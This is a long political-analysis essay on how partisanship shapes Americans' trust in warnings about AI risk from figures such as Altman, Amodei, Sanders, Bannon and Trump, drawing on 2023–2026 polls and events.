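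Among the public, it is hard to say whether Democrats or Republicans are more suspicious of AI executives' warnings. Harris found that Democrats are significantly less likely than Republicans to trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly, which might suggest that they would also doubt what the companies say. But in the Engagious tests, liberals were more convinced by the executives' warnings. Both results can be true, because people who distrust a company find its admission that its product is dangerous easier to believe than most things it says. To find out which party is more suspicious, pollsters would have to ask directly whether executives exaggerate the danger to benefit their companies, and compare the parties' answers.

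The usual reply to the objection is that a warning against one's own product can frighten customers, attract regulators and give plaintiffs something to quote in court, so an executive would be unlikely to issue one without believing it. A 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and colleagues is evidence that people reason this way. In it, a convicted criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones.

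Everything depends on how often an executive who saw no danger would issue the same warning. This can be written as a rule for updating a belief:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of a warning if it is not)

A hypothetical listener thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real (odds of 3 to 7), and that an executive who knew of a real danger would warn of it half the time. If she thinks warnings are bad for business, and that only 10% of executives who knew there was no danger would issue one, the warning multiplies her odds by five and raises her estimate to 68%. If she thinks warnings are good for business, and that 40% of those executives would issue one anyway, the same warning raises her odds by only a quarter and her estimate to 35%. Party could affect her estimate by changing how often she thinks executives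 would issue a warning when they knew there was no danger, without any disagreement about the technology.

By this standard, Altman sacrificed fairly little by giving his warning in 2023. He asked for licences that would apply to future systems, from a Congress that several senators at the hearing described as too slow to keep up with technology. He declined to endorse the pause, which would have hurt his company more, and OpenAI opposed California's safety bill the following year. When Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he had no equity in OpenAI, and Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman's answer made his warning look more disinterested than it was, because he had a small indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran.

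However, Altman wrote his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI company to advertise and no rivals to shut out. This is good evidence that he believed in the danger, but not that he wanted the licences. An executive can fear AI and also prefer rules that suit his firm, and the change in Altman's advice by 2025 fits that explanation at least as well as a bluff.

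At the end of the 2023 hearing, Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to anyone sitting next to him. In August 2024 he wrote in The Guardian that Altman had probably fooled both him and the Senate, citing Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI and the company's lobbying against regulation. Marcus had lost confidence in Altman but was no less worried about AI.

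## Dario Amodei and the White House's dispute with Anthropic

Unlike Altman, Dario Amodei did not soften his warnings when Trump returned to office, and the administration attacked him for them. Amodei led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 he and Altman both signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and Amodei has since put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. Like Musk, he builds the technology he warns about, and he has also written at length about the good it could do. He supported Kamala Harris against Trump in 2024, though few voters probably knew this.

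### From an accusation to a blacklisting

In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was scaring people to win rules that would hurt its competitors. Amodei replied by listing subjects on which Anthropic and the administration agreed, and he mentioned the company's contract with the Pentagon.

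In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic to give the military broader access to its Claude models or lose its $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis by Lawfare, a legal news site. Relations then seemed to improve. Anthropic signed the White House's voluntary AI accord on 29 September, and a photograph in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) shows Amodei watching Trump speak to reporters outside the West Wing that day. On 30 November Amodei announced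 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

The clash with Sacks dealt most directly with Amodei's warnings. The Pentagon dispute was over contract terms, so a Republican could side with Hegseth without having a view on whether AI might escape human control.

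### A small gap in an early poll

Research on elite cues predicts that Republicans would distrust Amodei because their leaders did, and that Democrats would warm to him because Trump's officials were punishing him. If Nicholson's experiments are a guide, Democrats' views should have shifted more than Republicans', because he found that people react against the other party's leaders more strongly than they follow their own.

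The Harris reputation ranking seems to contradict this. Anthropic came 15th out of 100 companies, and its scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only 1 point. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, told Axios that AI firms other than Anthropic had "all shifted to the right."

But Harris collected its ratings between 13 February and 3 March. Although the disagreement was already public, many respondents rated Anthropic before Hegseth set his deadline near the end of that period. Few if any did so after the formal designation, which came at about the time the interviews finished or just after. Axios published the scores in May and mentioned the administration's anger alongside them, so a reader could easily mistake them for the public's reaction to the blacklisting.

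The effect that the theory predicts may be present even though Anthropic's gap is only 1 point. If Republicans had warmed to AI companies in general by about as much as OpenAI's 12-point gap suggests, Anthropic missed out on about 11 points of that gain. With the sample sizes guessed earlier for OpenAI, the margin of error on that difference is 7 or 8 points, so the difference is probably real. Sacks's accusation may have caused it, but Altman's friendliness with Trump may instead have raised OpenAI's score. A 2024 score for Anthropic would help to separate these explanations, but Axios does not give one.

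### Choosing between Anthropic and Hegseth

Polls about the dispute itself show a much larger division. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) covers 1,976 adults interviewed on 25 February, before the blacklisting. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers 1,541 registered voters interviewed between 8 and 12 March, just after the blacklisting.

| Share who agree | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
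|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision to use lethal force | 81% | 81% | 0 |
| Technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even if the government objects | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| AI companies should be allowed to forbid uses such as domestic surveillance | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| Penalising Anthropic is government overreach (people aware of the dispute) | 57% | 39% | 18 |
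| Oppose using emergency laws to make AI companies comply | 57% | 29% | 28 |
| Side with Anthropic in its dispute with Hegseth | 78% | 14% | 64 |

The last row is from Change Research and the others are from Morning Consult. The parties agree about who should decide to kill, and mostly agree that companies should set limits. They disagree more as the questions get closer to a dispute with the administration, and most on the question that names Hegseth. Change Research writes that support for Anthropic "holds across party lines", but its own figures contradict this, since 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth. Anthropic's support outside the Democratic Party came mainly from independents, who preferred it by 60% to 17%.

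Many Republicans must have believed that companies should set limits and still sided with Hegseth when Anthropic did so. If the two samples had been the same people, at least 27% of Republicans (65 + 62 − 100) would have held both views. They would resemble Cohen's students, who preferred a welfare plan they would normally dislike once their own party backed it.

These findings have other possible explanations. Some Trump voters told Change Research that a company that accepts government money cannot tell the government how to use its product, and someone can hold that view without following any leader. The parties also disagreed about military AI in general. EMI-RS, a market research firm, found that Republicans supported AI companies' work on national security by 47% to 19%, while more Democrats opposed it than supported it. The blacklisting also took place between the two polls, so some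 of the wider division may be a response to the event rather than to Hegseth's name.

Democrats were probably reacting to Hegseth too. Only 4% of them took his side, but in Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), which named neither him nor Anthropic, 59% of all adults agreed that AI companies should make their technology available to the military. A good number of Democrats probably accept military AI in general but would not support Hegseth on it. If Democrats are about a third of adults and only 4% of them had agreed with the survey's statement, nearly nine in ten other adults would have had to agree for the total to reach 59%.

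The polling firm Slingshot Strategies came to a more hopeful conclusion about the parties. Its *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports "genuine praise across party lines" for Anthropic's refusal, but gives no percentages by party. The firm recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April. It told them what Anthropic had refused to do, and that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company and hired OpenAI, but left out Hegseth's argument. It then asked what they thought about AI in war, rather than whether Anthropic was right.

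Slingshot's finding is compatible with Change Research's. If a third of the people Slingshot recorded were Republicans, and 14% of those Republicans favoured Anthropic, about 50 would have spoken well of the company. That is enough to supply many favourable quotations, even though they would be a small minority of the Republicans recorded.

### Whether people know who he is

In late April, after two months of news about Anthropic, Verasight asked 2,000 adults about technology executives. It published the results in *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) and two companion pages, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk*.

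| April 2026 | Not familiar with him | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 50% | 12% | 13% |
| Sam Altman | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Elon Musk | 2% | 34% | 47% |

Verasight does not break these ratings down by party. But even if everyone who liked Amodei were a Democrat and everyone who disliked him were a Republican, most people in each party would still have had no opinion of him.

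Slingshot found that people's opinions of Musk's chatbot, Grok, depended less on the product than on how they already felt about Musk. Amodei's reputation could have only a limited effect on opinions of Claude or anything else, because few people know him well enough. Slingshot also read respondents a prediction by "an AI executive" that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and 48% reacted with fear or firm opposition. The executive was Amodei, but respondents weren't told this, so their reactions don't reflect what they thought of him.

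*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) found that 47% of registered voters had heard of Anthropic in mid-March, and that awareness was 20 points higher among Democrats than Republicans. Many Republicans had therefore missed both Amodei's warnings and their own leaders' attacks on him.

Anthropic's obscurity cannot fully explain the Harris result, however, because Harris asked people to rate only companies they knew at least somewhat. Those people may have known little about Anthropic except that it makes Claude. Even on 25 February, when the dispute was in the news, 56% of all adults told Morning Consult that they had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute.

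The early date of the Harris poll is a better explanation for its small gap than respect in both parties for a company that stands up to the government. The Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* argues that both of Anthropic's conditions resonated with a public already sceptical of AI. Republicans did share some of the company's concerns, and more of them called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous than called it necessary (45% to 40%). But although Republicans approved of the limit, very few approved of the defiance when they had to choose between the company and the defence secretary.

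### When the government restrained Anthropic

Six days after the June export-control order, Verasight asked in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) whom people trusted more to decide whether "the model" was safe. Among respondents, 30% chose the American government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% did not know enough to say. Someone who mainly wanted AI under control could have supported Anthropic in March, when it was trying to restrain the government, and the government in June, when it was restraining Anthropic. Verasight gives no figures by party for this question either, so its results don't show whether Democrats stayed loyal to Anthropic.

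There are signs that many would not have. In the same survey, 43% said that AI companies propose regulations mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% said mainly to protect the public. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) describes an August survey of Americans aged 18 to 34 by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three-quarters did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, compared with about 70% who distrusted Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Young voters lean Democratic, so cue theory would have predicted more trust in a man Trump's officials had punished. But if half the country did not know who Amodei was in April, many respondents were probably judging AI executives in general.

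The feud does not seem to have made Amodei's central warning partisan. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, three months after the blacklisting. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it. People tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, so both figures are probably too high, but the small difference between them is still informative. AIPI did not attribute the statement to anyone, and nobody seems to have published a poll that attributes it to Amodei and breaks the answers down by party.

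### Suspicion from left and right

In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at the company, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, and called for the industry to slow down.

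Democrats took the alarm seriously without backing Amodei. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes a House Democrat who wanted to "act with urgency". In Common Dreams' *Hit the Brakes* (2026), lawmakers ask for more than Amodei had offered, including liability laws and a ban on superintelligence. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money.

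The sharpest Republican attack came on 5 October, six days after Amodei appeared with Trump, when Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". According to *Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026), Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in its coming stock market listing while warning them that its product could lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead.

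Moreno and The American Prospect both doubted Amodei, but for opposite reasons. Moreno thought the warnings were at odds with asking people to invest their savings, while Wimbish and Dayen, in the Prospect, suspected that slowing down would suit a company short of money. If Moreno is right that frightening investors is a strange way to sell shares, the warnings look more sincere, because Amodei gave them even though they could hurt the sale.

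### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November Amodei had to defend himself against the charge that he wanted people to give up control. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Amodei's remark in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI, and an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". She noted that Amodei had said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

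Rival executives had taken the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Musk had recently repeated his view that superintelligence would make humans "like pet Labradors".

Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Castro reports that he distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes even when central control would be more efficient. He accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were automating the same kinds of work. Axios stood by its report.

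The accusation could hurt him with either party. Someone who remembers only the headline would think he favours the loss of human control that he is known for warning about. That week Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, said in a separate Axios interview that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". Many religious conservatives would agree with Moore, whatever they think of his party.

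No prominent Republican seems to have responded publicly to the report in its first days. The Democrats who spoke up were mostly responding to a different Axios story, published the day before, about Anthropic and OpenAI employees who feared that their companies' newest models were too dangerous to release. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes Democratic senators Mark Kelly, Brian Schatz and Chris Van Hollen, along with Bernie Sanders. Kelly said people inside the companies were sounding the alarm and called for independent examiners there. Sanders also cited the fears of those building AI and demanded that Congress pause advanced development, which would halt that work at Anthropic and its rivals.

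## Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon warning from opposite sides

Sanders's November call for a pause repeated a demand he had made two months earlier at an event with Steve Bannon. On 15 September 2026 the two men spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long conference in Washington hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. Sanders is a socialist who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, and Bannon helped run Trump's 2016 campaign and now hosts a political podcast. Party politics was mostly a complication for Musk, Hinton, Altman and Amodei, but the assembly's organisers made use of it by giving listeners on each side a speaker they might already trust.

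### What the two men said

Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic when the assembly took place, and Amodei had published an essay over the weekend promising to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay. That Monday, Trump dismissed fears for humanity's survival as "a hoax".

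Sanders told the audience that AI more intelligent than people would escape human control, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". He also warned that it could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He welcomed the companies' promises to slow down but said they were not enough, arguing that a driver racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. He called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" rather than a progressive or conservative issue.

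Bannon spoke next and said that Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". He described the possible harm from AI as a bottomless pit. He added that he and Sanders obviously disagreed about the president but were trying to rise above partisanship.

Sanders and Bannon agreed most about who was to blame, and much less about what to do next. Sanders said a handful of the richest people in the world were making virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and accused AI executives of wanting the public to bear the risk and pay for any bailouts while they kept the profits.

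| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| How to slow AI down | A law passed by Congress | Action by the president |
| China | A treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | Cut China off from American chips and other technology |
| Trump's part in the problem | His "ignorance" about AI is "truly embarrassing" | Technology companies are to blame for his unwillingness to regulate |

Bannon argued that legislation would be complicated and take too long. That is hard to dispute, since the House was about to leave Washington until after the election. But an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to, and this president had just called the danger a hoax. Bannon and Sanders also each preferred the branch of government where he had more influence. A Democrat who shared all of Bannon's fears might still refuse to give Trump more power over the industry, and a Republican might likewise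 oppose a law written by Sanders.

The disagreement about China is probably harder to bridge. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reports that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before dealing with domestic regulation, while Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate with Xi at their summit the following week. A treaty needs some trust between the two governments, and a quarantine would eliminate the little they have.

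These disagreements may, however, help persuade Republicans. Bannon accepted Sanders's account of the danger but rejected his remedy, so a Republican could do the same without supporting Sanders. Reuters' *US Senator Sanders and podcaster Bannon, longtime foes, to urge AI restrictions* (2026) notes that Bannon had criticised Trump's approach to AI but blamed the technology companies for it. A loyal Trump voter can accept that explanation more easily than one in which the president is ignorant.

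### A familiar name for every reader

Since any one partisan speaker puts off part of the country, a campaign can recruit several and hope that each audience notices its own.

The Future of Life Institute had already tried this with its 22 October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Hinton and Bannon both signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the signatories the institute most wanted to publicize. Bannon and Glenn Beck were from the right, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, was from the Democratic side. Other signatories included Prince Harry and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under both George W. Bush and Obama. The religious signatories included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim and the Pope's adviser on AI, Paolo Benanti. The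 scientists included several Nobel laureates as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called this the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The group was broad partly because the statement committed its signatories to so little. It called for a conditional prohibition but didn't specify who would enforce it or what would happen if China ignored it. Russell said it was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Bannon and Rice could both sign because neither had to choose between a treaty and a quarantine.

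A longer text was harder to agree on. In March 2026 the institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that Bannon and Rice also signed, along with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft. The principles include something to appeal to most constituencies, such as a ban on bailouts, protection for religious practice and criminal penalties for some executives. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of trade unions, supported only "the spirit" of the principles and issued its own statement asking for stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining. Many of the conservative signatories would presumably have refused to sign that statement.

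Outlets could pick the names that suited their readers. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the October statement on its site and introduced the signatories with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Bengio and Hinton. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) used photographs of Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon.

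The number of signatures grew from about 15,000 on the first day to more than 134,000, by the Future of Life Institute's count. Most of the people who signed were probably already worried about AI. A breakdown by party would be more useful than the total for judging the strategy, but the institute does not seem to have published one.

The institute's polls suggest that its message was popular without any names attached. In the survey it released with the October statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), conducted in February for the declaration, 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements, a format that avoids the bias towards agreement in AIPI's survey. Some 80% chose keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight, while 10%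 chose fast and lightly regulated development. The poll also found that 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe.

An advocacy group wrote these questions, and people's answers might change after they heard the best opposing arguments. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also overstated the October result when he said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% supported the unregulated status quo, but the other 95% presumably included people who were unsure. Still, if about two-thirds of the public accepts a proposal with no name attached, a famous endorser could lose more supporters than they could gain. The case for recruiting Bannon is then mostly defensive, because he might keep Republicans who already agree from later deciding that the idea belongs to Democrats.

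### Evidence from climate change

Researchers have studied how Republicans came to see climate change as a Democratic cause and what might reverse that. In *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change* (2018), the political scientists Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs used a survey experiment to test corrections from Republicans, Democrats, and scientists with no stated party on Americans who had just been shown misinformation about climate science. The corrections from Republicans worked best. Benegal and Scruggs argue that this is because a Republican who defends climate science is speaking against his party's interest, which gives listeners less reason to suspect his motives.

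Bannon was warning against AI while Trump's party was promoting it, so Republicans could not easily dismiss him as a partisan opponent. In the terms of Afrouzi and colleagues, he was both surprising and reliable, at least to Republicans who trusted him and had not heard him on the subject before.

By September 2026, however, Bannon's regular listeners had heard him discuss the subject so often that they could have predicted what he would say. He had also been feuding with Musk and other technology billionaires since at least the start of 2025, so attacking AI executives helped his side in a dispute within the Republican Party. A Republican who knew about that feud would not have seen him as speaking against his own interest.

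Bannon's task also differed from that of Benegal and Scruggs's speakers, who were correcting false claims about a subject on which climate scientists overwhelmingly agree. He was predicting a catastrophe about which AI researchers disagree, and he was asking for government action. A Republican who would accept a fact from a fellow Republican may be less willing to accept a forecast, especially one that leads to regulation.

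In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied how the partisan divide on climate arose. They measured how often news coverage of climate change carried messages from politicians of each party, and compared the results with polls from the same years. Messages from Democrats came first, and Republican scepticism followed. This suggests that Democrats who campaigned for climate action helped to drive Republicans away from it, as well as Republican politicians and the fossil fuel industry. Nicholson found the same backlash in his experiments, but here it developed over years of news coverage.

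The order of events is weaker evidence than an experiment, because Democrats talk about the climate most when they are trying to pass a law. Republicans may have been reacting to the law, or to conservative attacks on it, rather than to the Democrats in the news. But for AI the practical risk is similar whichever explanation is right, since Sanders was both talking about AI and trying to pass a law.

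Climate campaigners have also paired political opponents. In 2008 the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and the Republican Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker, sat together on a sofa in a television advertisement paid for by Al Gore's climate campaign and agreed that the country must address climate change. Republicans became more sceptical over the next few years, and in 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done in recent years. Nobody can say whether the advertisement persuaded anyone before then, but Gingrich's reversal shows that a campaign can lose a messenger as soon as his party makes him choose between the party and the cause.

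### Whether Sanders makes AI a left-wing cause

Sanders was highly visible in September 2026. Early in the month, he and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. On the day after the assembly he held the Senate briefing at which Hinton spoke, and Elizabeth Warren, another prominent progressive, backed a pause on advanced AI, as Stan reports. A CBS News headline quoted Sanders as saying that the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than that of nuclear weapons. A Republican who followed the news only loosely could have concluded that pausing AI was a progressive cause.

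Sanders drew criticism for a discussion he held on Capitol Hill in April that included two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. According to Pekingnology, a newsletter about China that published a transcript, Fox News reported that he was drawing scrutiny for "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials". A Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. In a post quoted by Responsible Statecraft, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, criticised him for "inviting foreign nationals" to tell America how to regulate AI.

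These critics could avoid arguing that AI was safe by accusing Sanders of being soft on China, where he was much easier to attack. The same charge would have been hard to make against Bannon, who had criticized the Chinese Communist Party for years and could present limits on AI as part of that fight.

At the assembly, Sanders blamed Congress under both parties, but he did not help his case by insulting Trump in the same speech. The insult carried the same risk as Hinton's, and Bannon tried to limit the damage with a polite remark about his and Sanders's different opinions of the president.

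Still, Republicans were more involved in AI regulation than they had been in climate policy for many years. The assembly's speakers included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, and Chip Roy, a conservative congressman from Texas. Roy said that God had given people dominion over the planet, much as the Democrat Wes Moore would in November. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from harmful chatbots. Merkley and Stecula argue that trouble comes when voters hear about an issue mainly from one party. Republicans could still hear concern about AI from both parties, though child safety is a much easier subject for a Republican governor than a ban on superintelligence.

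### What people could infer from seeing them together

Both men risked something by appearing with the other, and listeners may take that as a sign of sincerity. Sanders exposed himself to attack from hostile critics on the left. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) accused him and the union leaders who spoke of "politically legitimizing the fascist right", and pointed out that the programme also included Amy Kremer, who organised the Washington rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. It complained that Tegmark had introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical language. It also noted that Musk had given the institute $10 million in 2015, so some of the money behind the assembly came from the sort of billionaire its speakers were denouncing.

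That site is far to the left of nearly all Democrats, so the anger there is little evidence of how ordinary voters feel. But a moderate could have the same objection. Someone who thinks Bannon is a danger to democracy may care more about denying him a respectable platform than about his views on AI, and may also wonder what Sanders has agreed to overlook.

Seeing Sanders and Bannon together could make the warning more or less convincing to a viewer who dislikes only one of them. A Republican might reason that the danger must be real if the two men agree on it, or he might lose trust in Bannon. If dislike outweighs approval, as it did with Tesla, a joint appearance by two men who are each disliked by one party could put off more people than it attracts.

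An experiment in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014) points the other way. Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook asked Americans about an energy law and varied which politicians were said to support it. People told that one party backed the law tended to judge it by their feelings about that party. Party loyalty had less influence when the law had supporters in both parties. The assembly offered a similar bipartisan cue, but from two men at the far ends of their parties rather than from groups of ordinary legislators.

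Agreement between political opponents is stronger evidence when they have independent reasons for it. Sanders and Bannon disagree about Trump, immigration and most other things, but both distrusted technology billionaires long before they started to warn about superintelligence, which makes their agreement less convincing. Listeners who share that distrust will find the pair persuasive, while those who admire successful entrepreneurs may hear two populists with the same complaint.

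In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a column in the conservative outlet The Blaze, the writer endorses Sanders's warnings about jobs, privacy and unaccountable "tech oligarchs". Sanders did not change his mind, since he had already helped Glenn Beck with a 2023 book that gave the same warning about automation. The column is therefore better evidence against backlash than evidence that Republicans can accept a warning from Sanders, because the writer did not abandon his view when he heard it from a socialist. He also gave readers of The Blaze a conservative's permission to agree with Sanders, which may matter more than anything Sanders could have told them himself.

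### Who was listening

The audience probably needed little persuading. Several hundred people attended by invitation, and many of the speakers were campaigners, union leaders and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Sanders's April event had mainly attracted congressional staff and progressive activists. C-SPAN carried the assembly live on a Tuesday, but undecided voters who never think about AI probably didn't watch.

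News coverage brought the event to a wider audience. Reuters, Bloomberg, NPR and CBS all led their reports with the unusual pairing. Jewish World Review, which publishes many conservative columnists, reprinted the Bloomberg article under the label "Strange bedfellows". Without Bannon, conservative readers could easily have skipped the event as another Sanders speech against billionaires.

Some invented arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that hearing a warning from Bannon raises the share of Republicans who believe it by 6 points, that hearing one from Sanders lowers it by 3, and that for people who hear both the effects simply add up. Across all Republicans:

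change in belief = (share who hear Bannon × 6) − (share who hear Sanders × 3)

If 10% hear Bannon and 30% hear Sanders, belief falls by 0.3 points, even though hearing Bannon raises belief twice as much as hearing Sanders lowers it. If the two instead appear together, so that the 30% who hear Sanders also hear Bannon, belief rises by 0.9 points. The joint appearance helps by adding Bannon's name to coverage that Sanders would have received anyway. The 0.9-point figure would be lower if seeing Sanders beside him made Bannon less persuasive, which is quite possible.

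Bannon also speaks only for his party's populists, who distrust large companies. Many other Republicans want less regulation, more data centres and a quick victory over China. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said on the day of the assembly that a moratorium would lose the race. Bannon went to prison in 2024 for defying a congressional subpoena, and in 2025 he pleaded guilty to defrauding donors to a border wall. His admirers see him as a victim of political prosecutors, but business-minded Republicans in the suburbs may not see a warning from him as coming from their own side.

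Sanders has a wider following than Bannon and has often polled better than most national politicians, but his appeal to Republicans is limited. Neither man is an obvious messenger for people in the middle, who have no party loyalty to either and may find both too extreme. A retired admiral or an evangelical pastor who signed the October statement might do more to persuade them, though neither would have attracted as many reporters.

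No poll or experiment seems to have measured whether the joint appearance changed anyone's views on AI. A simple experiment could show four groups of people the same warning, either unsigned, signed by Sanders, signed by Bannon, or signed by both. Comparing the last group with the others would show whether the pairing has an effect beyond those of the two names separately, and whether Bannon is less persuasive to Republicans when Sanders's name appears with his.

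The existing polls give only hints about Bannon's influence on public opinion. The near-agreement between the parties in AIPI's June survey is hard to credit to him and the coalition, because YouGov's September figures showed liberals much more worried than conservatives about extinction, after Bannon had been warning about AI for at least a year. He may have prevented a wider gap, or had no effect outside his own audience. Even within that audience he was competing with Trump, whose signature he would need for the executive action he wanted.

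## Donald Trump's influence on Republican views of AI

A Republican who hears a warning from Bannon, Musk or Hinton has probably also heard something about AI from Donald Trump. If the warning makes her more worried and Trump's optimism then reassures her, a pollster will find no change and may conclude that the warning failed. Trump probably also has more influence on her than they do, because far more people hear him than hear Bannon or Hinton, and Republicans heavily preferred him to Musk in the 2025 polls.

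### What Trump has told Republicans about AI

In 2025 Trump treated AI as a race that America had to win. On his first day back in office he revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order, which had made companies share information with the government, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. He soon signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". His July plan contained more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Skadden (2025). In December he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Republicans who followed these moves would have gathered that the main dangers were regulation and China.

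The message became less consistent in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding security flaws in software that it alarmed the intelligence agencies, and NOTUS noticed a change in the administration's tone on AI safety. In May Trump postponed a signing ceremony for an order on AI oversight because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, but he signed an order on 2 June. Fortune (2026) reports that it let the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before their release, if the developer agreed. The order acknowledged that advanced AI creates new security problems as well as making the country stronger. Ten days later, Trump's Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models.

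In September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump went back to dismissing the danger. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, though he did not rule out every guardrail (Duster, 2026, *Trump warns against slowing down AI*). He then said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president, which Scribner (2026) counted as his third rejection of calls for regulation in three days (*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He called the experts' warnings a "sick conspiracy" (Hill, 2026, *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’*) and a hoax. He also promised that AI would be "more good than bad", but few voters would take this concession that AI will do some harm as a warning.

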